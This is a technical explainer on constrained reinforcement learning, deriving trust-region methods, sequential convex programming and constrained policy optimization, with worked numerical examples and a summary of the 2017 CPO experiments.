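# Trust-region and sequential convex programming methods for constrained reinforcement learning

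## Constrained reinforcement learning and local convex approximation

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a data-centre controller learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, and the aim is to find the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the expected cost under a limit. The cost usually represents danger or damage. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial arm that could break itself or hurt people working nearby while learning to assemble a new product.

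The optimisation problem in constrained reinforcement learning is non-convex. In a convex problem, every local optimum is global and standard solvers find it quickly, but neither is generally true of a non-convex problem. In his Stanford lecture slides *Sequential Convex Programming*, Boyd explains that local methods are fast but can miss the best solution, while global methods find it but are often slow. Trust-region methods and sequential convex programming (SCP) are both local methods. They build a convex approximation around the current solution, solve it, update the solution, and repeat.

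### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each time step the agent is in a state $s$ and picks an action $a$ from a policy $\pi_\theta(a|s)$, a probability distribution over actions that a neural network with parameters $\theta$ typically computes. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward $r$ and a cost $c$. With a discount factor $\gamma<1$ that shrinks later amounts, the return and the cost return are

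$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big],$$

and the problem is to maximise $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi)\le d$, where $d$ is the cost limit. A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible, and the constraint margin is $d-J_C(\pi)$, negative when the policy is infeasible. With several kinds of danger there are several costs, each with its own limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this expected cumulative form among the most popular in the field, because cost then has the same mathematical structure as reward.

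For example, a wheeled robot might move around a floor with goals and hazards. It receives a reward of 1 for each goal it reaches and incurs a cost of 1 for each time step it spends in a hazard. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the cost limit is 25. Without discounting, the robot should reach as many goals as it can while spending, on average, no more than 25 steps per episode in hazards.

### Four meanings of "safe"

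"On average" is doing a lot of work there. A robot that clips a hazard for 25 steps in every episode is feasible. So is one that avoids hazards perfectly in 39 episodes out of 40 and sits in one for the whole of the fortieth. People who call a method safe may have any of these in mind:

1. The final policy meets the limit. Whatever the robot did while learning does not count.
2. Every policy during training meets the limit. This matters when the robot learns on a real floor. Cost regret, the sum over training iterations of the amounts by which expected cost exceeded the limit, measures how far a run fell short.
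3. Every episode meets the limit, so that $\mathbb{P}_\pi[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\le d]=1$. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list a softer version that asks for this with at least some chosen probability.
4. No violation ever occurs: the robot never enters a hazard at all. Wachi and colleagues connect step-by-step constraints of this kind with planetary exploration and medical treatment, where researchers want them to hold during learning too.

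The CMDP constraint applies directly only to the first two, since both concern $J_C$. It also bounds the risk in individual episodes, because the probability of entering a hazard at least once cannot exceed the expected number of steps spent in hazards. A limit of 0.05 guarantees that at most one episode in twenty enters a hazard, while a limit of 25 is useless for this purpose because the bound is above 1.

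*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this into the cost function. For a tolerated probability $\beta$ and an episode of $T+1$ steps, an unsafe step costs $1-\beta/(T+1)$ and a safe one costs $-\beta/(T+1)$. The total is the number of unsafe steps minus $\beta$, so requiring a non-positive expected total gives the probability guarantee. With discounting, the guarantee can fail by an amount of order $\beta T(1-\gamma)$ unless the designer tightens the constraint. A policy can also meet the probability target but violate the constraint. With $\beta=0.05$, a robot that enters a hazard in one episode out of a hundred, but stays for 50 steps, averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode. That is ten times the limit, even though only 1% of episodes are unsafe. Enforcing the probability through the expectation can therefore rule out acceptable policies.

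### Why the problem is not convex

Suppose the robot passes two junctions, each with a short way and a long way, and ends up in a hazard only if it takes the short way at both. If it independently takes the short way with probability $p_1$ at the first junction and $p_2$ at the second, the cost, defined as the probability of reaching the hazard, is $p_1p_2$. With a cost limit of 0.1, the policies $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are feasible because both have zero cost, but the policy halfway between them, $(0.5,0.5)$, has cost 0.25 and is infeasible. The feasible set is therefore not convex, since a convex set contains every point on the line segment between any two of its members.

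*Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (Deshmukh, Chittepu and colleagues, 2026) traces the non-convexity of the return to such products, since the probability of a trajectory includes the product of the policy's probabilities at successive decisions. The network adds further curvature, even for a single decision. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a small example with three actions, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and a softmax that turns parameters into probabilities by exponentiating and then normalising them. Two parameter settings give expected rewards of about 0.667 and 0.518, which average 0.5923. Their midpoint gives 0.5917, slightly less than the average, so the expected reward is not concave in the parameters. If each reward is replaced by a cost equal to one minus the reward, the same calculation shows that the expected cost is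 not convex.

The difficulty comes partly from the choice of variables. Achiam and colleagues point out that linear programming finds an optimal policy for a finite CMDP with a known model. This method is unavailable in high-dimensional control, where the policy is a neural network and the dynamics are unknown.

### The surrogate and why it holds only nearby

The local approximation starts from the advantage function, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$. Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$. The advantage is what a single departure from the policy would gain. The performance-difference identity relates the returns of any two policies through it:

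$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

where $\rho^{\pi'}(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{P}(s_t=s\,|\,\pi')$ is the discounted share of time that $\pi'$ spends in $s$. The proof is short. Each advantage equals the expected value of $r_t+\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_t)$; summed along a trajectory of $\pi'$, the value terms cancel in pairs, leaving the return of $\pi'$ minus the starting value under $\pi$. The identity is exact, and it holds for cost with $A_C^\pi$ in place of $A^\pi$.

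It is also unusable as it stands, because the states must come from the new policy, which nobody has run yet. The standard remedy is to keep the old policy's states and change only the action probabilities:

$$L_\pi(\pi')=J(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Estimating this surrogate requires only data from the current policy, with each sampled action weighted by $\pi'(a|s)/\pi(a|s)$. At $\pi'=\pi$, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true return, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. The gradient alone does not determine how small the step must be.

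The two-junction example shows how the surrogate becomes inaccurate for large policy changes. Suppose the robot takes the short way with the same probability $p$ at both junctions, so that the true cost is $p^2$. If the probability changes to $p'$, the true cost becomes $p'^2$, but the surrogate, computed from the old policy's visits, is $2pp'-p^2$. The error is $(p'-p)^2$. Moving from $p=0.1$ to 0.2 gives a surrogate cost of 0.03 and a true cost of 0.04, which is a tolerable error. Moving to 0.5 gives a surrogate cost of 0.09 and a true cost of 0.25. Under a limit of 0.1, that step satisfies the approximate constraint even though its true cost is 2.5 times the limit. The old policy rarely reached the second junction by the short way, so the surrogate gives little weight to the danger there, although the new policy will arrive that way often.

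Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) prove the general version in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. The surrogate accounts for the first step at which the two policies choose different actions, but not for later ones, so its error comes from trajectories with two or more such steps. If the policies differ by at most $\alpha$ in total variation (half the summed absolute difference in action probabilities) at every state, and no advantage exceeds $\epsilon$ in absolute value, the error is at most $4\epsilon\gamma\alpha^2/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, this bound is nearly 4, which is large for policies that disagree one time in a hundred. It is a worst case, and typical errors can be far smaller.

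### The trust region and the natural gradient

A trust region is the set of new policies close enough to the current one for the surrogate to be reliable. The distance between two policies' parameters is a poor measure of how differently they behave, so these methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between action distributions, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\big(p(a)/q(a)\big)$, which is zero when the distributions agree and grows as they separate. Suppose the robot draws its steering command from a normal distribution. Shifting the mean by 0.1 changes its behaviour considerably if the standard deviation is 0.1, giving a divergence of 0.5, but hardly at all if the standard deviation is 1, giving a divergence of only 0.005.

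Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the method of Schulman and colleagues, solves at each iteration

$$\max_\theta\; L_{\theta_k}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar D_{KL}(\theta_k,\theta)\le\delta,$$

where the bar denotes an average over states that the current policy visits. Their theory would call for a penalty on the largest divergence at any state, but the penalty coefficient it prescribes makes the steps prohibitively small, and a limit at every state means too many constraints. The average is a heuristic replacement, and they say so.

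To compute a step, TRPO linearises the surrogate, with gradient $g$, and expands the divergence to second order. The divergence and its gradient both vanish at the current policy, so what remains is $\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k)$, where $H$ is the Fisher matrix. This small convex problem has a closed-form solution:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1}g}}\;H^{-1}g.$$

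The direction $H^{-1}g$ is the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy's behaviour. For networks with thousands of parameters, the conjugate gradient algorithm approximates $H^{-1}g$ from products of $H$ with vectors, without forming $H$ itself. About ten iterations were enough in the TRPO experiments. A line search then shortens the step until the full surrogate improves and the full divergence is within $\delta$. Without the line search, some steps were large enough to severely degrade the policy's performance.

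Fixing the divergence rather than a step-size coefficient improved results in simulated locomotion. Averaged over five runs, TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk, while the natural gradient with a fixed penalty coefficient never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward, even with the best coefficient found. Non-convexity does not always prevent policy gradient methods from reaching a near-optimal return. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that in a finite problem without cost constraints, the natural gradient with exact gradients comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ iterations, regardless of the number of states. The theorem does not cover problems with a cost limit, a network or noisy samples.

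### Sequential convex programming

SCP comes from numerical optimisation, where engineers use it for problems such as planning a rocket's descent. The task is to minimise $f_0(x)$ subject to $f_i(x)\le0$, where some of these functions are non-convex. In Boyd's version, each pass runs as follows:

1. Convexify: replace each non-convex function with a convex approximation $\hat f_i$ around the current point $x_k$, for instance its tangent.
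2. Solve the convex subproblem inside a trust region around $x_k$.
3. Compare the improvement that the approximation predicted with the improvement in the original functions.
4. Accept the new point if the actual improvement is at least some fraction of the predicted one (typically a tenth), and enlarge the region slightly. Otherwise stay at $x_k$ and shrink the region, typically by half.

The comparison of actual and predicted improvement uses a penalised objective, $\phi(x)=f_0(x)+\lambda\sum_i\max(f_i(x),0)$, so that reducing either the objective or the constraint violations counts as progress. Other versions distinguish more cases when judging a step. *Successive Convexification* (2018) rejects the step if the ratio of actual to predicted improvement is very low, accepts it but shrinks the region if the ratio is mediocre, leaves the region unchanged if the ratio is good, and enlarges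 it if the two improvements match closely. Both this paper and *Successive Convexification of Non-Convex Optimal Control Problems and Its Convergence Properties* (2016) solve every subproblem to full optimality, whereas classical trust-region methods require only a sufficient decrease along a line. Each iteration therefore takes somewhat more computation, but fewer iterations are needed.

Boyd describes the method as a heuristic that can fail to find an optimal or even a feasible point, and its result often depends on the starting point. On a 20-variable example, runs from ten starting points typically ended at objective values between −60 and −50, while the proven lower bound on the optimal value was about −66.5.

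The subproblem can also have no feasible point even when the original problem has many. In the junctions example, the true cost is $p^2$ and the limit is 0.1, so any $p$ up to about 0.32 is feasible. If the current point is $p=0.9$ and the trust region allows a change of at most 0.2, then $p'$ must be at least 0.7. But the constraint linearised at 0.9 requires $0.81+1.8(p'-0.9)\le0.1$, or $p'\le0.51$, so no $p'$ satisfies both. Even without a trust region, several linearised constraints can contradict each other because each tangent is inaccurate away from the current point.

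Slack variables keep the subproblem feasible. Each constraint becomes $\hat f_i(x)\le\xi_i$ with $\xi_i\ge0$, and the objective gains a penalty $\lambda\sum_i\xi_i$, so the solver can exceed a limit but is penalized for doing so. In the example, with a heavy penalty, the best available move is to 0.7. The predicted fall in cost is 0.36 and the actual fall is 0.32, a ratio of 0.89, so the step is accepted. The new policy is still infeasible, but two such steps bring the robot to 0.5, where the next subproblem has a solution without slack.

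Trajectory planners call the slack on the equations of motion "virtual control". *Successive Convexification for 6-DoF Mars Rocket Powered Landing with Free-Final-Time* (2018) uses it to keep each subproblem feasible, and trust regions to keep its solution bounded. Slack also ensures that the predicted improvement is never negative, as *Convex Optimization for Trajectory Generation* (2021) explains, because the current trajectory, with slack equal to its own violations, is always a candidate solution. A predicted improvement of zero means that the current trajectory already solves the subproblem. With slack, however, solving the subproblem no longer guarantees that the limits are satisfied. Instead of adding slack, constrained policy methods often take recovery steps, which only lower the constraint cost, until a subproblem is feasible again.

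### The primal-dual alternative

Primal-dual methods never impose the cost limit on an individual step. They maximise $J(\pi)-\nu\,(J_C(\pi)-d)$, where the Lagrange multiplier $\nu\ge0$ is the price of cost in units of reward, and adjust the price as training goes on:

$$\nu_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\nu_k+\eta_k\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big),$$

with $\eta_k$ a learning rate. If the robot averages 40 hazard steps against a limit of 25 and $\eta_k=0.01$, the price rises by 0.15; when it averages fewer than 25 the price falls, stopping at zero. The policy update can be any ordinary reinforcement-learning step, so there is no convex subproblem to become infeasible. But the price moves only after a violation has happened, and Achiam and colleagues note that only the policy at convergence, not those on the way, carries a guarantee of meeting the limit.

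### A policy update as one pass of SCP

Like an SCP iteration, a TRPO update approximates the problem around the current point, solves the convex approximation inside a trust region, and tests the result. Deshmukh and colleagues show that the exact improvement in return, written in terms of the log ratio between new and old action probabilities, is a difference of two convex functions, which SCP can handle directly. Restricting the calculation to one decision at a time recovers TRPO's surrogate. Their version optimises reward without a cost limit. Its proofs cover small tabular problems with exact solves, and the variance of the estimate of the exact objective grows exponentially with the horizon.

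Unlike classical trust-region methods, TRPO does not compare actual with predicted improvement. Its line search evaluates the surrogate objective and the KL divergence, both estimated from the old policy's data. The new policy's true return is known only after the agent has run it, and even then TRPO does not undo a disappointing step or resize the trust region ($\delta$ stayed at 0.01 in all the original experiments). This is a minor drawback for reward, but for cost it means that the agent discovers a constraint violation only after running a policy that violates the constraint.

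These methods handle constraints differently. Constrained policy optimisation includes the linearised cost limit in every trust-region step and bounds how far one step can exceed the limit. Successive convex approximation (SCA) averages random convex surrogates of the objective and constraints over many iterations and aims for a KKT point, a feasible point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. Sequential convex programming (SCP) over planned actions can use a model of the dynamics to check a step before the robot moves. Proponents of primal-dual methods doubt that keeping every step feasible is worth the effort.

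## Constrained policy optimization: enforcing the cost limit in every step

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) adds the cost limit to the TRPO update as a second constraint. Achiam and colleagues presented it in 2017 as the first general-purpose way to train neural-network policies with a guarantee of near-feasibility at every iteration. Primal-dual methods react to a violation only after it has happened. CPO uses the same data that give the gradient of the return to estimate the gradient of the cost. It can therefore estimate which directions raise the cost, and by how much, before it changes the policy, and pick a step that stays under the limit.

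Each step enforces the cost limit only as accurately as the surrogate cost approximates the true cost, so CPO relies on a theorem that bounds the surrogate's error.

### A bound on the surrogate's error

Let $L_\pi(\pi')$ be the surrogate return of a new policy $\pi'$, computed from the old policy $\pi$. For any two policies,

$$\big|J(\pi')-L_\pi(\pi')\big|\le\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon^{\pi'}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big],\qquad \epsilon^{\pi'}=\max_s\Big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\Big|.$$

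The expectation on the right is the total variation between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states the old policy visits, so the agent can estimate it from data it already has. The quantity $\epsilon^{\pi'}$ is the most that the expected return from any state could change if the agent chose one action by the new policy and then went back to the old one. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is the square of the effective horizon. With $\gamma=0.99$, the horizon is 100 steps and the factor is 10,000.

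The lower bound limits how far the true return can fall below its surrogate, and the upper bound, with cost advantages in place of reward advantages, limits how far the true cost can exceed its surrogate.

The proof starts from the fact that the surrogate differs from the true return only in weighting the states by $\rho^\pi$ instead of $\rho^{\pi'}$. The error is therefore at most $\epsilon^{\pi'}\|\rho^{\pi'}-\rho^\pi\|_1/(1-\gamma)$. A change in the action probabilities at one state shifts the distribution of the next state by at most twice the total variation there, and discounting limits how long that shift can go on affecting later states. Adding up these effects gives

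$$\|\rho^{\pi'}-\rho^{\pi}\|_1\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big],$$

and substituting this into the error gives the theorem.

TRPO's earlier bound used the largest total variation at any state, $\alpha$, and the largest advantage of any action, $\epsilon$. Since the old policy's advantages average to zero in every state, $\epsilon^{\pi'}$ is at most $2\alpha\epsilon$. Replacing $\epsilon^{\pi'}$ with $2\alpha\epsilon$ and the average total variation with $\alpha$ turns the new bound into the old one, $4\epsilon\gamma\alpha^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the new bound is never looser. The new bound also gives some theoretical support for TRPO's heuristic of limiting only the average divergence. However, $\epsilon^{\pi'}$ is still a maximum over all states, including those the agent has rarely visited.

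The theorem holds with any function of the state in place of $V^\pi$, provided the same function is used in both the surrogate and $\epsilon^{\pi'}$, so an inaccurate value network does not invalidate it. Using the new policy's own value function would reduce the error to zero, but finding it for every candidate policy would take far too much computation.

### From a guaranteed update to a practical one

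Trust-region methods limit the KL divergence, not the total variation. Pinsker's inequality connects the two: at each state the total variation is at most $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, and the same relation holds between their averages. Achiam and colleagues use it to write down an update that would never break the limit. With $L^C_{\pi_k}$ for the surrogate cost, it is

$$\max_\pi\; L_{\pi_k}(\pi)-\alpha_k\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad L^C_{\pi_k}(\pi)+\beta_k\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)}\le d,$$

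where $\beta_k=\sqrt2\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, $\epsilon_C$ is the cost version of $\epsilon^{\pi'}$, and $\alpha_k$ is the same expression for reward. The left side of the constraint is an upper bound on the new policy's true cost, so every new policy is feasible, and the return never falls. If the first policy is feasible, each subproblem has a solution too, because keeping the current policy incurs no penalty.

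The steps are very small, however. Suppose the current policy's cost is 5 below the limit, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_C=1$. Then $\beta_k$ is about 14,000. Even a step that left the surrogate cost unchanged could have an average divergence of at most $(5/14{,}000)^2$, or about $1.3\times10^{-7}$. This is almost 80,000 times smaller than the 0.01 that TRPO allows. If a robot's steering command has a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean could shift by at most about 0.00005, compared with 0.014 under TRPO.

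CPO drops both penalties and uses a trust region instead:

$$\max_\pi\; L_{\pi_k}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L^C_{\pi_k}(\pi)\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The theorem then gives a weaker guarantee. The first of these inequalities is Proposition 1 of the CPO paper and the second is Proposition 2:

$$J(\pi_{k+1})\ge J(\pi_k)-\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon^{\pi_{k+1}}}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C^{\pi_{k+1}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

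If the current policy $\pi_k$ is feasible, it is itself a candidate in the subproblem, so the chosen policy's surrogate return is at least $J(\pi_k)$. The true return can then fall below $J(\pi_k)$ only by the surrogate's error. If the current policy is infeasible, CPO may have to give up return to bring the cost down. The subproblem also keeps the surrogate cost at or below $d$, so the true cost can exceed $d$ only by the surrogate's error. This excess does not build up across updates, because each update uses a new measurement of the current policy's cost and compares it with the same $d$.

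### How much the guarantee is worth

With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_C=1$, Proposition 2 allows the cost to exceed the limit by about 1,400. This guarantee rules nothing out if the cost is at most 1 per step, because no policy's discounted total can then exceed $1/(1-\gamma)=100$. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma=0.995$ in their experiments, with cost limits between 0.1 and 10. At that discount factor, the permitted excess rises to about 5,600 and the maximum possible total to 200.

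Changing the settings does not easily make the bound useful. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta$ would have to be about $5\times10^{-9}$ to reduce the permitted excess to 1, which would bring back the tiny steps that CPO was meant to avoid. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_C=1$, the bound drops below the largest possible total only when $\gamma$ is under about 0.88, an effective horizon of eight steps. Setting $\epsilon_C=1$ is not pessimistic, since it means only that in the worst state the new policy's next action adds one discounted unsafe step on average.

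The excess still goes to zero as the trust region shrinks, so the qualitative result holds. In smooth problems it falls faster than the formula implies, because $\epsilon_C$ also shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one. In the two-junction example, the surrogate's error was the square of the change in probability, so it falls roughly in proportion to $\delta$ rather than $\sqrt\delta$.

The bound is loose at high discount factors partly because its proof allows a shift in the visited states to persist for the whole horizon. In many systems the shift fades. A robot's current position, for example, may not depend on a slightly different turn it made a minute ago. Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, point out that TRPO and its relatives perform best with $\gamma$ close to 1, where the bound diverges. They replace one factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ with a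 coefficient that measures how quickly the state distribution under the new policy stops depending on where it started. In a finite problem with $N$ states, the coefficient is at most $(N-1)/(1-\gamma|\lambda_2|)$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the new policy's transition matrix.

For a two-state system with $\lambda_2=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the coefficient is about 2 instead of 100. Applying the same argument to cost reduces the permitted excess from 1,400 to about 28, which is now below the possible total. This improvement helps explain why large discount factors work, but it doesn't give a usable number for a robot because the coefficient depends on the dynamics under a policy that nobody has run. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) and *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also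 find that the older guarantee becomes trivial as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and derive separate bounds for long-run average reward.

### Solving the subproblem

To solve the trust-region version for a large network, CPO approximates it as TRPO does and linearises the cost too. Let $x=\theta-\theta_k$ be the step, $g$ the gradient of the return, $b$ the gradient of the cost, and $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ the constraint margin with its sign reversed. With one cost, the convex subproblem is

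$$\max_x\; g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^\top x\le0,\qquad \tfrac12x^\top Hx\le\delta.$$

Geometrically, the last constraint is an ellipsoid around the current policy, and the cost constraint cuts it with a plane.

The algorithm solves the dual problem, whose variables are a multiplier $\lambda$ for the trust region and a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ for the cost. Writing $q=g^\top H^{-1}g$, $r=g^\top H^{-1}b$ and $s=b^\top H^{-1}b$, the dual is

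$$\max_{\lambda\ge0,\;\nu\ge0}\;-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\big(q-2r\nu+s\nu^2\big)+\nu c-\lambda\delta,$$

and its solution gives the step $x=\frac1\lambda H^{-1}(g-\nu b)$. With $m$ costs there are $m+1$ dual variables, however large the network, so the dual is much easier to solve than the original.

With a single cost there is a closed form, and it has four cases:

- If $c>0$ and $c^2/s>2\delta$, the plane lies beyond the reach of the trust region and no feasible step exists.
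- If $c<0$ and $c^2/s>2\delta$, the whole trust region satisfies the cost constraint, and CPO takes the TRPO step.
- If the plane cuts the trust region but the TRPO step already satisfies the constraint, CPO takes the TRPO step again.
- Otherwise the best step lies on the plane, with $\lambda=\sqrt{(q-r^2/s)/(2\delta-c^2/s)}$ and $\nu=(r+\lambda c)/s$.

In the last case the step splits into two parts:

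$$x=-\frac{c}{s}H^{-1}b+\sqrt{\frac{2\delta-c^2/s}{q-r^2/s}}\,\Big(H^{-1}g-\frac rsH^{-1}b\Big).$$

The first part is the shortest step to the plane, with distance measured by $H$. The second uses the rest of the trust region to raise the return without changing the linearised cost. The original paper's dual and closed form assume $x^\top Hx\le\delta$, without the ½ that appears in its subproblem, so $\delta$ in those formulas is twice the limit on the divergence.

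Like TRPO, CPO uses conjugate gradients to compute products with $H^{-1}$. The humanoid policy in the 2017 experiments has about 9,000 parameters, so its Fisher matrix would have about 81 million entries. CPO needs both $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$, which takes one more solve than TRPO. Each additional cost requires another solve.

A backtracking line search then shortens the step until the surrogate cost and the divergence, both estimated from samples without linearisation, satisfy their limits. *Second Order Algorithms*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, lists the same sequence: compute the gradient, find the step direction, search for a step size that satisfies the constraint, and update the network. As in TRPO, the line search uses only the old policy's data, so it catches errors in the linearisation but not in the surrogate.

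### A two-parameter example

Suppose a policy has two parameters, with $H$ equal to the identity matrix, $g=(1,1)$ and $b=(1,0)$. Both parameters raise the return equally, but only the first raises the cost. Let the trust region be a circle of radius 0.2 ($\delta=0.02$), and let $c=-0.05$, which puts the current policy slightly under the cost limit.

TRPO ignores the cost and moves along $g$ to the edge of the circle, a step of $(0.141,0.141)$. This raises the linearised cost by 0.141, which exceeds the available margin of 0.05 by 0.091. For CPO, $q=2$, $r=1$ and $s=1$, which gives $\lambda=5.16$ and $\nu=0.74$. Its step is $(0.050,0.194)$, which uses the whole margin on the first parameter and puts the rest of the movement into the second. The predicted gain in return is 0.244, against 0.283 for TRPO, so meeting the limit reduces the gain by about 14%.

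Shortening the TRPO step until it met the limit would have reduced the predicted gain much more. The shortened step is $(0.05,0.05)$, with a predicted gain of 0.1. The practical reason to put the constraint inside the subproblem is that the step can then change direction as well as length.

The same setup with other values of $c$ shows how the update behaves on both sides of the limit:

| $c$ | Step | Predicted change in return | Linearised cost minus limit after the step |
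|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | (0.141, 0.141) | +0.283 | −0.159 |
| −0.05 | (0.050, 0.194) | +0.244 | 0 |
| +0.10 | (−0.100, 0.173) | +0.073 | 0 |
| +0.30 | (−0.200, 0) | −0.200 | +0.100 |

At $c=+0.1$ the policy is already infeasible, but the trust region still reaches the limit, so CPO repairs the violation and raises the return in a single step. At $c=+0.3$ the plane is 0.3 away and the circle extends only 0.2, so no feasible step exists. CPO then takes a recovery step, reducing the cost as fast as the trust region permits:

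$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

In the example, the recovery step is $(-0.2,0)$, which leaves an excess of 0.1. If the linearisation is accurate, the next update starts from the third row of the table and can return to the limit. The recovery direction is also continuous with the ordinary update. At $c=+0.2$ the plane just touches the circle, so the only feasible step is $(-0.2,0)$, the same as the recovery step. The recovery step is also followed by a line search.

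A primal-dual update with the same trust region moves along $H^{-1}(g-\nu b)$ to the edge of the circle. In this example, the update is the TRPO step when $\nu=0$ and exactly the CPO step when $\nu=0.74$. CPO computes $\nu$ from scratch at each update so that the linearised cost meets the limit, whereas a primal-dual method adjusts the value from the previous iteration.

When the constraint affects the step, CPO's update meets the linearised cost limit exactly, so any underestimate of the cost causes a violation. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) describes a method whose trust region lies inside CPO's, with a size set by a parameter $\beta$. As $\beta$ falls to zero, the region grows to fill the interior of CPO's, and the method's approximate update approaches CPO's.

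### A safety margin through cost shaping

Achiam and colleagues recommend a safety margin because the algorithm relies on many approximations of the problem it is meant to solve. They replace the cost $C$ with $C^+=C+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is never negative, so a policy that keeps the total of $C^+$ under the limit also keeps the total of $C$ under it.

In the experiments, the cost is 1 for each unsafe state, and $\Delta$ is the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. A network with one hidden layer of 32 units predicts this probability, and the algorithm retrains the network at every iteration. The look-ahead is 5 steps for the simplest agent and 20 for the others that use it.

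An ant walking towards a forbidden area thus incurs some cost before it crosses the boundary. Shaping also makes a sparse cost smoother. Without it, the cost is zero until the agent makes a mistake, and the data contain little information about which earlier actions led to it.

### The 2017 experiments

Because the guarantee is so loose, the case for CPO depends on how it behaves in practice. Achiam and colleagues tested it on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running fast along a circle, but incurs a cost of 1 for each step spent outside a narrow strip through the middle. For the simplest agent, the circle has a radius of 15 and the strip extends 2.5 to either side of the centre, so the most rewarding path lies mostly outside it. The strip has no walls, so only the cost keeps the agent inside. In Gather, the agent earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a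 cost of 1 for each bomb.

The experiments used three agents: a point mass with two controls, a four-legged "ant" with eight, and a humanoid with ten. The humanoid was used only in the Circle task. Every agent's policy network had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the divergence limit was 0.01 for all three agents.

| Task | Steps per episode | Cost limit | Steps of data per update |
|---|---|---|---|
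| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 5 | 50,000 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 | 50,000 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 | 50,000 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 | 100,000 |

The Gather limits are strict. In Point-Gather, which has eight bombs and two apples, a limit of 0.1 allows roughly one bomb every ten episodes.

The main comparison was with primal-dual optimisation. The researchers gave the primal-dual method the same trust region, line search and network, so that the methods differed only in how they obtained the multiplier. They also ran unconstrained TRPO, which confirmed that the most rewarding behaviour in each task broke the limit. They averaged the results over five runs for the point mass and ten for the other agents.

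CPO approximately enforced the limit in all five tasks, and in the two point-mass tasks its cost followed the limit almost exactly. The primal-dual method usually ended with a feasible policy but often violated the limit during training because its multiplier lagged behind changes in the cost. In Ant-Circle, the ant stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350, and the cost then spiked. CPO has no such lag because it recomputes the multiplier for each step.

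Starting with a large multiplier does not solve the problem. In the point-mass tasks, an initial multiplier of 1,000 kept the cost under the limit but substantially reduced the return. A large initial multiplier also does not protect against a behaviour that the agent discovers later, after the multiplier has fallen.

A fixed penalty did worse. The researchers trained TRPO on the reward minus a constant times the shaped cost, with constants of 1, 5 and 50. (The paper prints a plus sign, which Achiam's later thesis changes to a minus.) In Ant-Circle, a constant of 1 produced policies that collected reward but accumulated enormous costs. With a constant of 5, the policies avoided cost but never learned to collect any reward. A suitable constant, if one exists, lies in a narrow range that nobody knows beforehand, whereas CPO needs only the cost limit, which is meaningful in the task.

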